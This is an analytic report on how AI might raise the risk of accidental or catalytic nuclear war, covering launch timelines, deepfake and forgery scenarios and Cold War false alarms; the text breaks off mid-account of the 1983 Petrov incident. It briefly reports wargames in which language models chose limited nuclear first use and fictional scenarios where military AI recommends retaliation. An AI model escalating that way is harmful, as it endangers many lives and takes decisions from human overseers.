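# Accidental nuclear war and AI: information overload, system complexity and third parties with cheap cyber tools

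## How a nuclear war could start without anyone planning it

An accidental nuclear war is one that neither side planned or wanted. People usually imagine a leader ordering a launch because a sensor shows missiles that do not exist, or because an intelligence service mistakes an exercise for the start of an attack. Any of the nine states with nuclear weapons (China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could in principle make such a mistake. Military planners and arms control specialists now disagree about whether artificial intelligence makes it more likely.

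### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguished three kinds in a June 2025 paper on military AI and nuclear risk. In deliberate escalation, a state means to escalate: a government that is losing a conventional war might use a nuclear weapon to stop the invading army. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts on purpose but does not foresee that its act will cross a rival's threshold. Suppose one side disables a satellite to hamper the other's conventional forces, and the same satellite also watches for nuclear attack. The victim may conclude that a nuclear strike is on its way. (Specialists call this sharing of equipment between nuclear and conventional missions entanglement, and US early-warning satellites are an example.)

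Accidental escalation results from a mistaken or unauthorized act. *Preventing the Unthinkable* (2022), a study by The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies of how Russia and the West might escalate, includes a scenario in which Russian forces hit a NATO target by mistake.

The categories can be hard to separate. In another HCSS scenario, Russia attacks intentionally but on the basis of wrong intelligence, so it is debatable which label fits. "Accidental" in this report's title is therefore meant broadly and includes inadvertent escalation. An outsider might also deliberately provoke a war between two nuclear states. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) discusses this as catalytic nuclear war.

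CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, pointed out that wars have rarely broken out without a decision by political leaders. This is a good reason to doubt that armies will slide into war by themselves. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger of a false alarm, because a leader who launches an attack in response to one is still making a decision, but based on false information.

### From a sensor reading to a launch order

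Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the system of people, sensors, networks and procedures that detects an attack and carries orders to nuclear forces. The American system, which is the best documented, has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, phone lines and flying command posts (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The armed services added pieces over decades, and nobody designed the system as a whole.

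This system has to meet what officials call the "always/never" requirement. The weapons must always work when the president orders a launch, even if an attack has already damaged the network, and must never go off without that order. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) calls the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control. The two conflict. Fast, redundant links to the missile crews help ensure that an order gets through, but every extra code and check that guards against a mistaken launch takes time.

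The time available depends on where the missiles come from. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) works through the case of Russian missiles fired at the United States. Blair was a former missile launch officer who became a prominent critic of plans for rapid launch.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | An infrared satellite picks up the hot plume of a rising missile and alerts the warning teams |
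| 4 | Assessment | The teams report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America |
| 4–9 | Conference | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and call whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | Briefing | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, describes the threat and the possible responses |
| 10–17 | Decision | The president deliberates, while ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight (minutes 10–15) |
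| 17–20 | Transmission | The president chooses a response and proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon's war room sends the order |
| 20–27 | Launch | Crews check the order's codes and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27–30 | Impact | The first Russian warheads explode |

Early warning is supposed to use at least two independent kinds of sensor, so that a fault in one does not look like an attack. Hays describes this as a requirement of the whole system. But in Blair's sequence, the president has already heard the response options when the radars start to confirm (or fail to confirm) what the satellites detected, so the check happens during the decision rather than before it.

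Estimates differ on how much of the half hour the president would have. Blair estimates about seven minutes, including some further briefing. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best for weighing options. The president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement, and Lewis notes that nobody can recall the order once it is sent, even if the alarm turns out to be false.

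The conference is a weaker safeguard than it seems. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers among the participants. But according to Blair, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

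Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes' warning for an intercontinental attack, but only minutes for missiles fired from submarines or from within the region. India and Pakistan are neighbors, so their leaders would always have only minutes. The chain of events leading to a launch also may not end with a leader's decision. The Soviet Union built a semi-automated system called Perimetr, which the nuclear strategist Austin Long describes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Once someone had activated it and certain conditions held, it would enable a launch with no further action by the leadership. According to Long, Soviet leaders built it because they had no clear line of succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate the decision to them.

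### Launch on warning

The race against the clock matters only if a leader means to fire before the enemy's warheads land. Doing so is called launch on warning. The case for it comes mainly from the land-based missiles, which sit in fixed silos that an attacker can target. Among the declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, is a 1968 history from the US Air Force's bomber and missile command. It already favored firing on warning as an answer to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit the silos first. The option entered official US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. (The vocabulary is a nuisance. Lewis calls this option "launch under attack", a phrase Hays keeps for waiting until the first warheads have exploded.)

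Analysts disagree about whether the United States would launch on warning. The Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On "Hair Trigger" Alert* denies that the country relies on doing so. It argues that although the missiles can fire within minutes of an order, the president has several possible responses and need not choose between using the missiles and losing them. Hays interprets US plans as containing elements of firing on warning, firing after the first explosions and riding out the whole attack, and thinks Washington keeps its preference vague on purpose so that no enemy can plan around it.

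Blair's own timeline partly supports the Heritage side. American submarines begin firing only at minute 35 to 40, after Russian warheads have started to land. A president who waited might lose the silos but would still have the submarines. Waiting is riskier if the attack targets the leaders themselves, who might not live to give the order. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, singled out such an attack as the most worrying threat to the time leaders have to decide.

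A false alarm can start a nuclear war only if a leader believes it and decides that waiting is worse than launching. AI could plausibly affect both the belief and the decision, though the evidence for each effect would be quite different.

### Where bad information gets in

Sensors are the obvious place for an error or attack to start, and the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 began in the warning system. Warning software has to tell real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and, as Hays adds, false alarms that an intruder has planted. Cortino and Murphy worry that AI could help an attacker corrupt orders as well as sensor data. They also worry that a cyberattack on a supporting system might look like an attempt to disable the nuclear force, and that the wrong country might be blamed. Orders can also go wrong without an attacker. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted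 a practice launch order as a real one.

Intelligence reports are slower, and the path from a bad one to a president is harder to see. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), who ran the Pentagon's AI programs as an Air Force general, describes how this could happen. An analyst uses a chatbot for a routine, non-nuclear assessment, parts of the text end up in a broader assessment, and that assessment informs nuclear planning. By then, nobody may remember or have recorded that a machine wrote some of it.

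Anyone can publish through the public media. Shanahan gives the example of a deepfake, a realistic AI-made recording, in which a political or military leader appears to make a statement about a crisis. Even if it didn't fool the warning teams, such a forgery could do damage by swaying public opinion or misleading officials who see it before anyone has checked it.

At a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists held in February 2026, one panelist argued that delay can be useful in a nuclear crisis, because diplomacy through human channels lets states move slowly and with restraint. A forged or garbled message between governments gives leaders false information and also discredits the channel they would use to check other false information.

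These routes also affect one another. Hays imagines a crisis in Europe after months of cyberattacks. Diplomacy has collapsed and Russia is dispersing its mobile missiles. US satellites then detect ambiguous heat signatures, and radars in the far north pick up unusual reflections. No one has launched anything, yet the American command system moves to its most sensitive posture. The same readings would presumably cause much less alarm in a quiet week. Leaders have only a few minutes to interpret them, and what they have read and heard over the previous month affects how they do so.

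### What AI might change

The known uses of AI in 2026 are mostly near nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or in its supporting functions. The Pentagon is bringing AI into NC3 cybersecurity, but Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are a lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Long says machine-learning tools already help sort the satellite images used for much of US nuclear and conventional targeting. Early warning remains semi-automated, with people interpreting the data, though Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes Pentagon plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data.

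Little of this conflicts with the pledges some governments have made to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) points out that it is unclear what human control means when the human depends on an AI-generated assessment and has no time to check its basis.

People who think AI raises the risk of accidental war make three separate claims, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

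One claim is that AI causes information overload. It produces and collects more material than people can check and weigh in the time they have, so they accept a false item or leave a true one unread. Agahi accepts that analysts may struggle with the volume in a crisis, but regards AI as part of the solution, since software can also sort and discard material. An incident would support the overload claim only if the quantity of information caused the error, rather than a single convincing falsehood.

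Another worry is complexity. Information comes from many fast, interdependent sources of uncertain origin, so nobody can tell where an assessment came from or whether two reports that agree are independent. The US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, by Shanahan's count, and many non-nuclear networks feed into them. An error in one AI model could spread to others, and people under stress are prone to automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Long is less worried, at least about early warning. An AI system might raise a false alarm, but Long thinks this risk is probably modest compared with that of the semi-automated assessment already in use. Neither view is backed by a known failure rate, so for now this is a disagreement between informed judgments.

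If AI makes forgery and hacking cheap, an outsider such as a small state, a criminal gang or even one person might feed false information into a confrontation between nuclear powers. Besides having the tools, the outsider would have to reach a source that leaders trust, or a system whose failure they would interpret as an attack.

Five questions help in judging how an incident or experiment bears on these claims: what false input arose, who believed it, what action followed, what stopped it, and how far it was from nuclear use. The launch sequence gives a rough scale for that distance. An alarm that a duty officer dismisses in the third minute is much further from nuclear use than one serious enough to wake a president. What stopped the incident matters just as much. A second sensor that contradicts the first is a designed safeguard and should work again, but there is less reason to count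 on the same result if everything depended on one officer's hunch.

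## The argument that a third party could set off a war between nuclear states

In the late 1950s, American strategists began to worry that a small country with a few nuclear weapons could drag the United States and the Soviet Union into a war with each other. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst that starts a reaction without being changed by it. Many of them thought it unworkable. The political scientist James Johnson revived the idea in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021), arguing that AI and cyber tools now give even groups without nuclear weapons a way to attempt it.

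### The Cold War version

Herman Kahn, a prominent American nuclear strategist, described the idea in *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. In the version people usually discussed, the third, fourth or fifth most powerful country gets the top two to destroy each other and so moves up two places. Kahn did not rule this out, but he doubted that any government would take such a risk or manage to carry out the plan. His stronger reason for doubt was that he expected the superpowers to adopt slow-reacting forces, with many stopping points before all-out war, which an outsider would find much harder to set off.

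Kahn listed five ways a nuclear war might start, roughly from most to least likely, with accidental war first and catalytic war last. He considered even accidental war improbable, but admitted that nobody could realistically estimate the odds.

Kahn took another kind of catalytic war more seriously, in which a desperate country decides that only a wider war can save it. Suppose India is losing a war against China. Indian leaders could solve their problem by inducing the United States to strike China and Russia, and they might not care how they did it. This motive is easier to believe in than the ambition to climb two places in the rankings, because a country that faces defeat has less to lose. Kahn also suggested a broader definition that covers any use of military or diplomatic power to draw in larger nations or widen a conflict. By that definition, the First World War was catalytic, with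 Serbia and Austria as the catalysts.

Donald Kobe's 1962 article, which Johnson treats as the classic statement of the theory of catalytic war, describes a false-flag operation in which the third party attacks one nuclear power so that the victim blames the other. The victim retaliates, the other side retaliates in turn, and the war continues without further action by the third party. Fred Iklé had objected in 1960 that a plotter could expect its own destruction if anyone discovered what it had done.

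Thomas Schelling, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict, thought fiction made it look too simple for a third party to set off a war between nuclear states. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, Cairo bombs Washington and the Americans retaliate against Russia. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, Schelling complained that the plot needed false alarms, misunderstandings, small nuclear powers and two large countries that were planning a war anyway.

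Kahn's first reason for doubt has held up better than his second. A government that plotted such a war would still risk its own destruction, but the superpowers did not limit themselves to slow forces with many points at which a launch could be stopped. The United States, for example, adopted the option to launch on warning. However, Johnson credits better warning systems and direct communication between Washington and Moscow with reducing the danger during the Cold War.

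### What Johnson changed

Cold War theorists mostly imagined that the third party would be a nuclear-armed government. Johnson is more concerned with terrorists, criminals and hackers who work for a state. They could set off a war without a bomb or a real attack, by convincing the leaders of one nuclear power that another was about to strike.

The argument relies on what Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". If striking first would greatly reduce the damage a country suffers, its leaders may attack only because they think the enemy is about to. The enemy knows this, so it has the same reason to strike first. An outsider may only need to create that fear to start a war. In *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021), Johnson therefore counts catalytic escalation, the kind a third party sets off, as unintentional, alongside inadvertent and accidental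 escalation. Although the third party acts on purpose, neither of the states that end up fighting wanted the war.

Johnson argues that a third party could set off a nuclear war more easily now than in 1960 because of information complexity, greater automation of NC3, and disinformation. He adds that there are more pairs of nuclear rivals than during the Cold War, each with its own doctrine and idea of what counts as a provocation.

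**Information complexity.** The US Air Force describes its data problem with four Vs:

- Volume: sensors collect far more data points than before.
- Velocity: the data arrive very fast.
- Variety: they come in many formats from many kinds of source.
- Veracity: much of the material is noise or repetition.

The US Navy has also reported being overwhelmed by the data its existing systems collect. Data of poor veracity has to be checked, but volume, velocity and variety make checking slow.

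Johnson describes three ways this excess of data can lead to escalation. Leaders rely on information from their NC3 systems, so they make worse decisions if an intruder has corrupted those systems. Leaders who feel they know less than their rival may abandon their usual caution and strike first. The added complexity can also cause errors, because safety equipment interacts with the rest of the system in ways its engineers did not foresee.

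The step from poor information to greater risk-taking is the weakest in the argument. In the journal article, Johnson attributes the risk-taking to a lack of information. In his shorter version for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, he writes that leaders overwhelmed with information might take more risk. A leader can have too much data and too little knowledge at the same time, but hesitation seems just as natural a response, and Johnson offers no measurement to show which is more common.

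His argument about pattern-finding is better. People read ambiguous evidence in light of what they already believe, and in a crisis they believe the worst. The more reports they receive, the more likely some will seem to form a pattern, such as a few routine troop movements that look like preparations for war.

Duplicate sensors and backup links make it unlikely that a single fault would start a war. Johnson worries about several faults at once, where a malfunction in one system causes alarms in others and operators trust the software too much to question it. He expects insecure governments to automate most. A regime that fears a first strike, or its own officers, has a reason to involve few people. He suggests North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps China, though he notes that China has kept warheads apart from missiles and that he knows of no evidence that Beijing has delegated launch authority.

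One of his supporting facts is wrong, or at least badly put. He writes that operators at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, have less than three minutes to assess a warning and decide whether to authorize a nuclear response. The operators do have to assess a warning quickly, but only the president can authorize a launch.

**Disinformation.** Johnson wrote before today's image and video generators existed, but he expected amateurs to be able to make convincing forgeries cheaply and in bulk. His most relevant example is a fake news story about Israel that drew a nuclear threat from a Pakistani minister in 2016. In 2017, someone sent fake alerts ordering US military personnel to leave South Korea, and a fabricated video on Russian social media showed an American bomber dropping a dummy nuclear bomb on a building in Lithuania. In 2019, thieves cloned an energy executive's voice. These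 cases show that people can be fooled, including some in high office, but Johnson does not report that any country changed the readiness of its nuclear forces as a result.

Johnson says that these conditions reinforce one another but doesn't explain in much detail how. Presumably, a military with too much data would let software sort it. If an outsider got a forgery past the software, analysts would trust it more because it had passed. Forgeries that fooled nobody would still take time to check. And once officials knew that fakes were circulating, they might start to doubt true reports, including a rival's honest assurance that it was not about to attack.

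### Three imagined crises

Johnson illustrates the argument with fictional scenarios. Each assumes that two nuclear rivals are already in a crisis, that at least one of them lacks information the other has, and that the technique it depicts works today or soon will. So the scenarios cannot be evidence that the techniques work.

In the false-flag scenario, a non-state group attacks two rival states with manipulated data, floods of social media posts or some other deception. Each state blames the other. One becomes convinced that an attack is coming and strikes first, which its rival sees as unprovoked aggression. Johnson calls this a double-sided catalytic attack.

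In the missile scenario, a third party floods social media and crowdsourced intelligence sites with fake satellite pictures and location data that seem to show one state moving its truck-mounted nuclear missiles. The other state cannot tell whether the material is genuine. Under growing pressure to respond, its leaders launch what they believe is a preemptive strike.

In the deepfake scenario, a state hires hackers to fake a video of a second state's commanders plotting an attack on a third. The hackers leak it into the third state's AI-assisted intelligence system. The third state escalates, and the second, afraid of losing its leadership in a first strike, escalates too. This is much closer to the Cold War version, because the instigator is a government. Iklé's objection applies in full. If the hackers talk or an investigator traces the payment, the government that hired them will have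 two nuclear-armed enemies.

Johnson adds a scenario in which a state's proxy flies a swarm of small drones over a rival's territory and the rival interprets this as preparation for an attack. He describes strikes, retaliation and "strategic consequences", but he doesn't explain in any of the four scenarios why the fighting becomes nuclear, which is the most important step.

### Multiplying the conditions

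In the missile scenario, State A is the country that appears to be moving its missiles, and State B is the country frightened by this. If they are in a crisis and someone attempts the deception, at least five more things have to happen for it to set off a war. The table gives the probability of each in a mild crisis and in a severe one. The numbers are invented and only illustrate the arithmetic.

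| Condition, if everything above it has happened | Mild crisis | Severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| The forgeries reach B's analysts or public and look real | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B's own satellites and agents fail to disprove them in time | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A's denials fail to convince B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| B's leaders strike first instead of waiting | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The fighting becomes nuclear | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **All five** | **0.0015 (about 1 in 670)** | **0.024 (about 1 in 42)** |

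Each condition in the mild case looks plausible on its own, but the product of their probabilities is small, which is why skeptics say that too much has to go wrong. In a severe crisis, the product is 16 times larger, even though no single probability more than triples. The conditions are not independent, because the same tension that makes leaders expect an attack also makes them distrust denials and gives them less time to check. Multiplying probabilities estimated for an ordinary week therefore greatly understates the risk during a severe crisis.

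If AI made the fakes perfect, the first probability in the table would rise from 0.5 to 1, but this alone would only double the total. Raising the chance that B fails to disprove the fakes from 0.2 to 0.6 would triple it. The total therefore depends heavily on whether B has other ways to find out where A's missiles are. Better fakes would probably raise the second probability too, because they would be harder to disprove.

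Cheap tools might matter more because they allow more attempts. If each attempt had a 0.0015 probability of causing a nuclear war, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 14% chance of causing at least one. The attempts would not be independent, though, because after exposing a dozen fakes, B's government would presumably be more suspicious of the thirteenth.

Splitting a scenario into more steps tends to make it look less likely. The missile scenario is only one of many possible routes to war, so a low probability for it is not an estimate of the total risk. The table also leaves out the chance that anyone attempts it.

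### Objections to the argument

Johnson made the scenarios up, and he defends the practice in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI. He argues that fiction can reveal chains of failure that ordinary analysis misses, and that it makes policymakers think about technology, human behavior and ambiguity together. This is a fair defense of scenarios as a planning tool, but it does not show how likely the scenarios are. Johnson seems to recognize this, since his 2021 article ends by calling for war games to test whether the conditions he describes change people's decisions.

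#### Leaders can wait

Leaders also have strong reasons to wait. Kahn thought that decision-makers who were consciously in control of events would usually hold back from pressing the button and accept the risks of doing so. The early Cold War seemed to support his view. In *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a study for the RAND Corporation, the strategist Bernard Brodie pointed to Soviet restraint over Berlin and the hasty Soviet retreat in the Cuban Missile Crisis. He judged accidental war possible but less likely than some people supposed.

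Johnson replies that people under pressure make fast, intuitive judgments, and that a leader who has just suffered an attack faces demands at home to name a culprit and hit back. In the Modern War Institute article, he recalls that at the height of the Cuban crisis the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack. The example is also evidence against his argument, because the United States did not launch.

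He also concedes there that the missile scenario could end harmlessly. Software might identify the forgery or its source in time, or the accused state might use private diplomatic channels to reassure its rival. He answers that a forgery is very hard to contain once it has gone viral. That is true of the public, but B's government only has to establish the truth for itself, and it may have satellites that can help.

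#### Tracing the attacker

If investigators have become better at attribution (establishing who carried out an attack), as many people in the field believe, a false flag cyberattack should be less likely to succeed. Johnson regards attribution as inherently difficult in cyberspace and expects leaders in a crisis to be less careful about evidence. He allows that a falsely accused state could calm the situation if it could identify the real attackers and act against them.

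Speed matters more here than eventual accuracy. An investigation that finds the culprit in three weeks will deter a government that fears punishment, but it will not help a president who has to decide in ten minutes. Most false-flag scenarios do not involve such a short deadline, though. With no missile in flight, leaders can usually take another day to assess a hacked network or a leaked video, unless they have already convinced themselves that an attack is imminent.

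The double-sided attack also has a weakness that Johnson does not discuss. Each state knows that it did not attack the other. If they share what they know, both will learn that they have been accused of something they did not do, which strongly suggests that a third party is involved. The deception works only while they are not talking, or while neither believes the other.

#### Who would want this?

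Few groups would gain from a nuclear war. Criminals want money, and a war would destroy most of what they could steal. Hackers who work for a government generally share its goals, and that government can be punished. Most militant movements have people and territory they hope to keep.

Johnson says his article is about the means available to third parties, not their motives, though he refers several times to groups with an "apocalyptic" view of the world. Such groups exist. Al-Qaeda, for example, sought nuclear weapons and said it wanted to use them. But a group would also need the skill and patience to carry out the deception, and that combination must be rare.

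The objection is weaker than it looks, because the third party does not have to want a nuclear war. It could want to cause a border clash, stop peace talks or humiliate a rival, and misjudge what follows. Far more groups have aims like these than want a nuclear war. The desperate country in Kahn's example wanted to be rescued. Johnson imagines a terrorist attack with many casualties in India or Pakistan, followed by a propaganda campaign to make the crisis worse. The people behind it might hope for a conventional war and give little thought to what comes after.

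#### Who could do it?

Johnson concedes in a note to the article that an attack on a state's NC3 would need considerable expertise and detailed knowledge of the target, and would be beyond opportunistic or less sophisticated groups. He also thinks it highly unlikely that a non-state group could compromise a missile submarine by stealing launch codes and sending a false order.

These concessions remove the most frightening version of the argument, in which a lone hacker breaks into the warning system. Johnson expects AI to make such attacks easier, and AI models have become much better at hacking since he wrote. But he thinks non-state actors' main opportunity is to manipulate the information around nuclear decisions. His scenarios for this are consistent with the concessions, because posting forged pictures on social media does not require access to NC3. However, a careful government would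 have good reason to distrust pictures from that source.

### The claim that AI will not start a nuclear war

Johnson has kept the idea of catalytic war, though his more recent scenarios put more emphasis on AI systems that the rival states operate. According to *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a favorable review in Arms Control Today, Johnson repeats in his 2023 book *AI and the Bomb* that an outsider's deliberate action is becoming a more plausible trigger. The book opens with a war between the United States and China that lasts less than two hours and that neither side can explain afterward.

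Neither scenario in Johnson's 2025 note has a third-party instigator. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. AI systems on both sides interpret each new move as a threat, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In the other, China has invaded Taiwan, and the AI on an American ship mistakes a reconnaissance drone swarm for an attack and fires on it. Chinese AI recommends retaliation, including a limited nuclear demonstration, and the retaliation goes ahead before the people in charge fully understand the situation.

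That last step assumes that someone has put software in control of a nuclear weapon or agreed to obey the software without question. Peter Singer, who writes about military technology, argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that no government is likely to do either. He says that an AI would have to resist every enemy attempt to manipulate its inputs, which has proved very difficult, and that there are no data from nuclear wars to train it on. His main reason is political. He argues that leaders are too confident in their own judgment to surrender the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to share power. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

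This is persuasive, though Soviet leaders moved partway toward automatic launch when they built Perimetr. Johnson himself is critical of the killer-robot story. In 2021 he warned of a growing gap between people's fears about AI and its actual military capabilities, which he blamed on *The Terminator* and similar fiction (*In the AI age, the world must work together to limit*).

But Singer's argument hardly applies to the 2021 scenarios, because people make the fatal decisions in them. Singer says that AI is making a nuclear war started by humans more likely. Militaries are learning to deceive one another's AI systems, and forged images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. He also worries that a crisis shorter than the Cuban one might not give officials time to reconsider. In the Cuban crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options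 in the first few days and then dropped them.

Singer thinks that hypersonic gliders, which can maneuver around radars, could cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes. This may be too pessimistic for the countries with the best satellites, whose infrared sensors can still detect the rocket that launches a glider. Their leaders would mainly lose radar confirmation and a clear idea of the target, rather than the first alert. Without that information, they would find it harder to rule out a forged report that happened to agree with the first alert.

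Leo Keay is skeptical for a different reason. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defense institute RUSI, Keay argues that AI will mainly change how people think about escalation. Keay ran hundreds of simulated crises with language models, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The models tended to use nuclear weapons first when they were about to lose a conventional war in the region, and usually in a limited way. Keay's exercises with human players suggested the same threshold.

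If real leaders behave like this, a forged video or fake satellite pictures are unlikely to take two countries from peace to nuclear war within hours. The third party would first have to start a conventional war, or find one already going badly for one side. Keay does not describe any simulation in which a third party planted false evidence, so the results cannot show how much difference it would make in such a war.

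## False alarms in early-warning systems, 1979–1983

Between November 1979 and September 1983, American and Soviet early-warning systems gave several false warnings of nuclear attack. These alarms involved neither AI nor third parties, but they are the best-documented cases of how people in command posts react when a screen shows incoming missiles, and they come up in most arguments about AI and false alarms.

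Minor false alarms were routine. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, their report for the Armed Services Committee, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conference calls that American officers held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate possible launches.

| Type of conference | Purpose | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers check a harmless detection or a change to a sensor | 3,703 |
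| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers check a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, join the call | 4 |
| Missile attack | The president joins | 0 |

The routine calls averaged about seven a day. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites must be sensitive enough to detect every launch, so they also pick up similar infrared signals from other sources on the ground and in the atmosphere. Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet practice launch, and the other two began in NORAD's computers.

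### The test data at NORAD, November 1979

On November 9, 1979, the displays at NORAD's underground headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), technicians were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow crossed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

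Wright (2015) points out in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the alarm looked like an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and silos, and that it did not seem to be a local glitch because other command posts could see it too. Those posts could see it only because NORAD's computers automatically sent them the same warning.

The most useful account is a top-secret report by Harold Brown, the defense secretary. Odom forwarded it to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Some satellite and radar data went straight to the Pentagon's war room and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Within about a minute, officers there noticed that the sensors were working normally and showed no attack. They dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes, which was quick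 but perhaps not quick enough if missiles had come from a nearby submarine.

By then, NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's flying command post had taken off without him. Kimball (2019), who heads the Arms Control Association, writes that US bomber and missile forces also went on full alert. But Brown told Carter in a secret report, written within two weeks of the event, that commanders had ordered no increased alert for any nuclear forces. Brown's report is probably the better evidence, although he had an interest in reassuring the president.

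The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the alarm and complained privately to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger."

The accident was preventable, since NORAD had already asked for a separate computer for testing software and the Air Force had refused for lack of money. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million to set up a separate test facility, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress.

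### The faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on June 3, 1980, a display at SAC showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States. The count quickly jumped to 200. SAC called NORAD, whose staff saw no missiles. SAC's duty officer ordered the bomber crews to start their engines anyway, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape an attack.

SAC's display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display also began to show missiles. These soon included 220 that had supposedly already landed, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter.

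Hart and Goldwater list three signs of the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong.

The response kept growing after the officers stopped believing the alarm. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Such a conference triggers precautions of its own, so the Pacific Command's flying command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed there was no threat. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a chronology for NORAD, notes that the Atlantic Command also wrongly reported missiles from submarines during the conference. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first alarm.

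The cause of the false alarm was a faulty chip that reportedly cost 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what the other command posts saw.

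After June 3, engineers installed software to catch a repeat of the error. On June 6, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The fault came back, the new software did not stop it, and SAC crews started their engines again. Brown told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that after repeated false alarms, someone might ignore a real one.

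NORAD then changed the format of the test messages and added a display that showed what it was sending. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers, at least under most conditions.

Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, recalled in a memoir that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched. Odom then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski believed the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute from calling President Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

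The National Security Archive dates this incident to November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. Kimball dates it to June 3, 1980. June seems more likely because that alarm came in the middle of the night and the faulty chip would produce a number like 2,200, made up only of 2s and zeros. Gates may have combined the two incidents. If the rest of the story is accurate, the conference records understate the alarm's danger, because the president's adviser had already decided that the country should retaliate even though nobody had called a missile attack conference.

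### Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

The evidence about the Soviet alarm is much thinner. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that there are almost no documents on such accidents, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the tension of autumn 1983, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. On the night of September 26, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at the Soviet bunker that received the warning satellites' data. His computer reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more.

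The satellites had only recently entered service, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. The usual explanation for the fault is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds, at an angle that occurs near the autumn equinox, resembled the plumes of rising missiles to the satellite's sensors.

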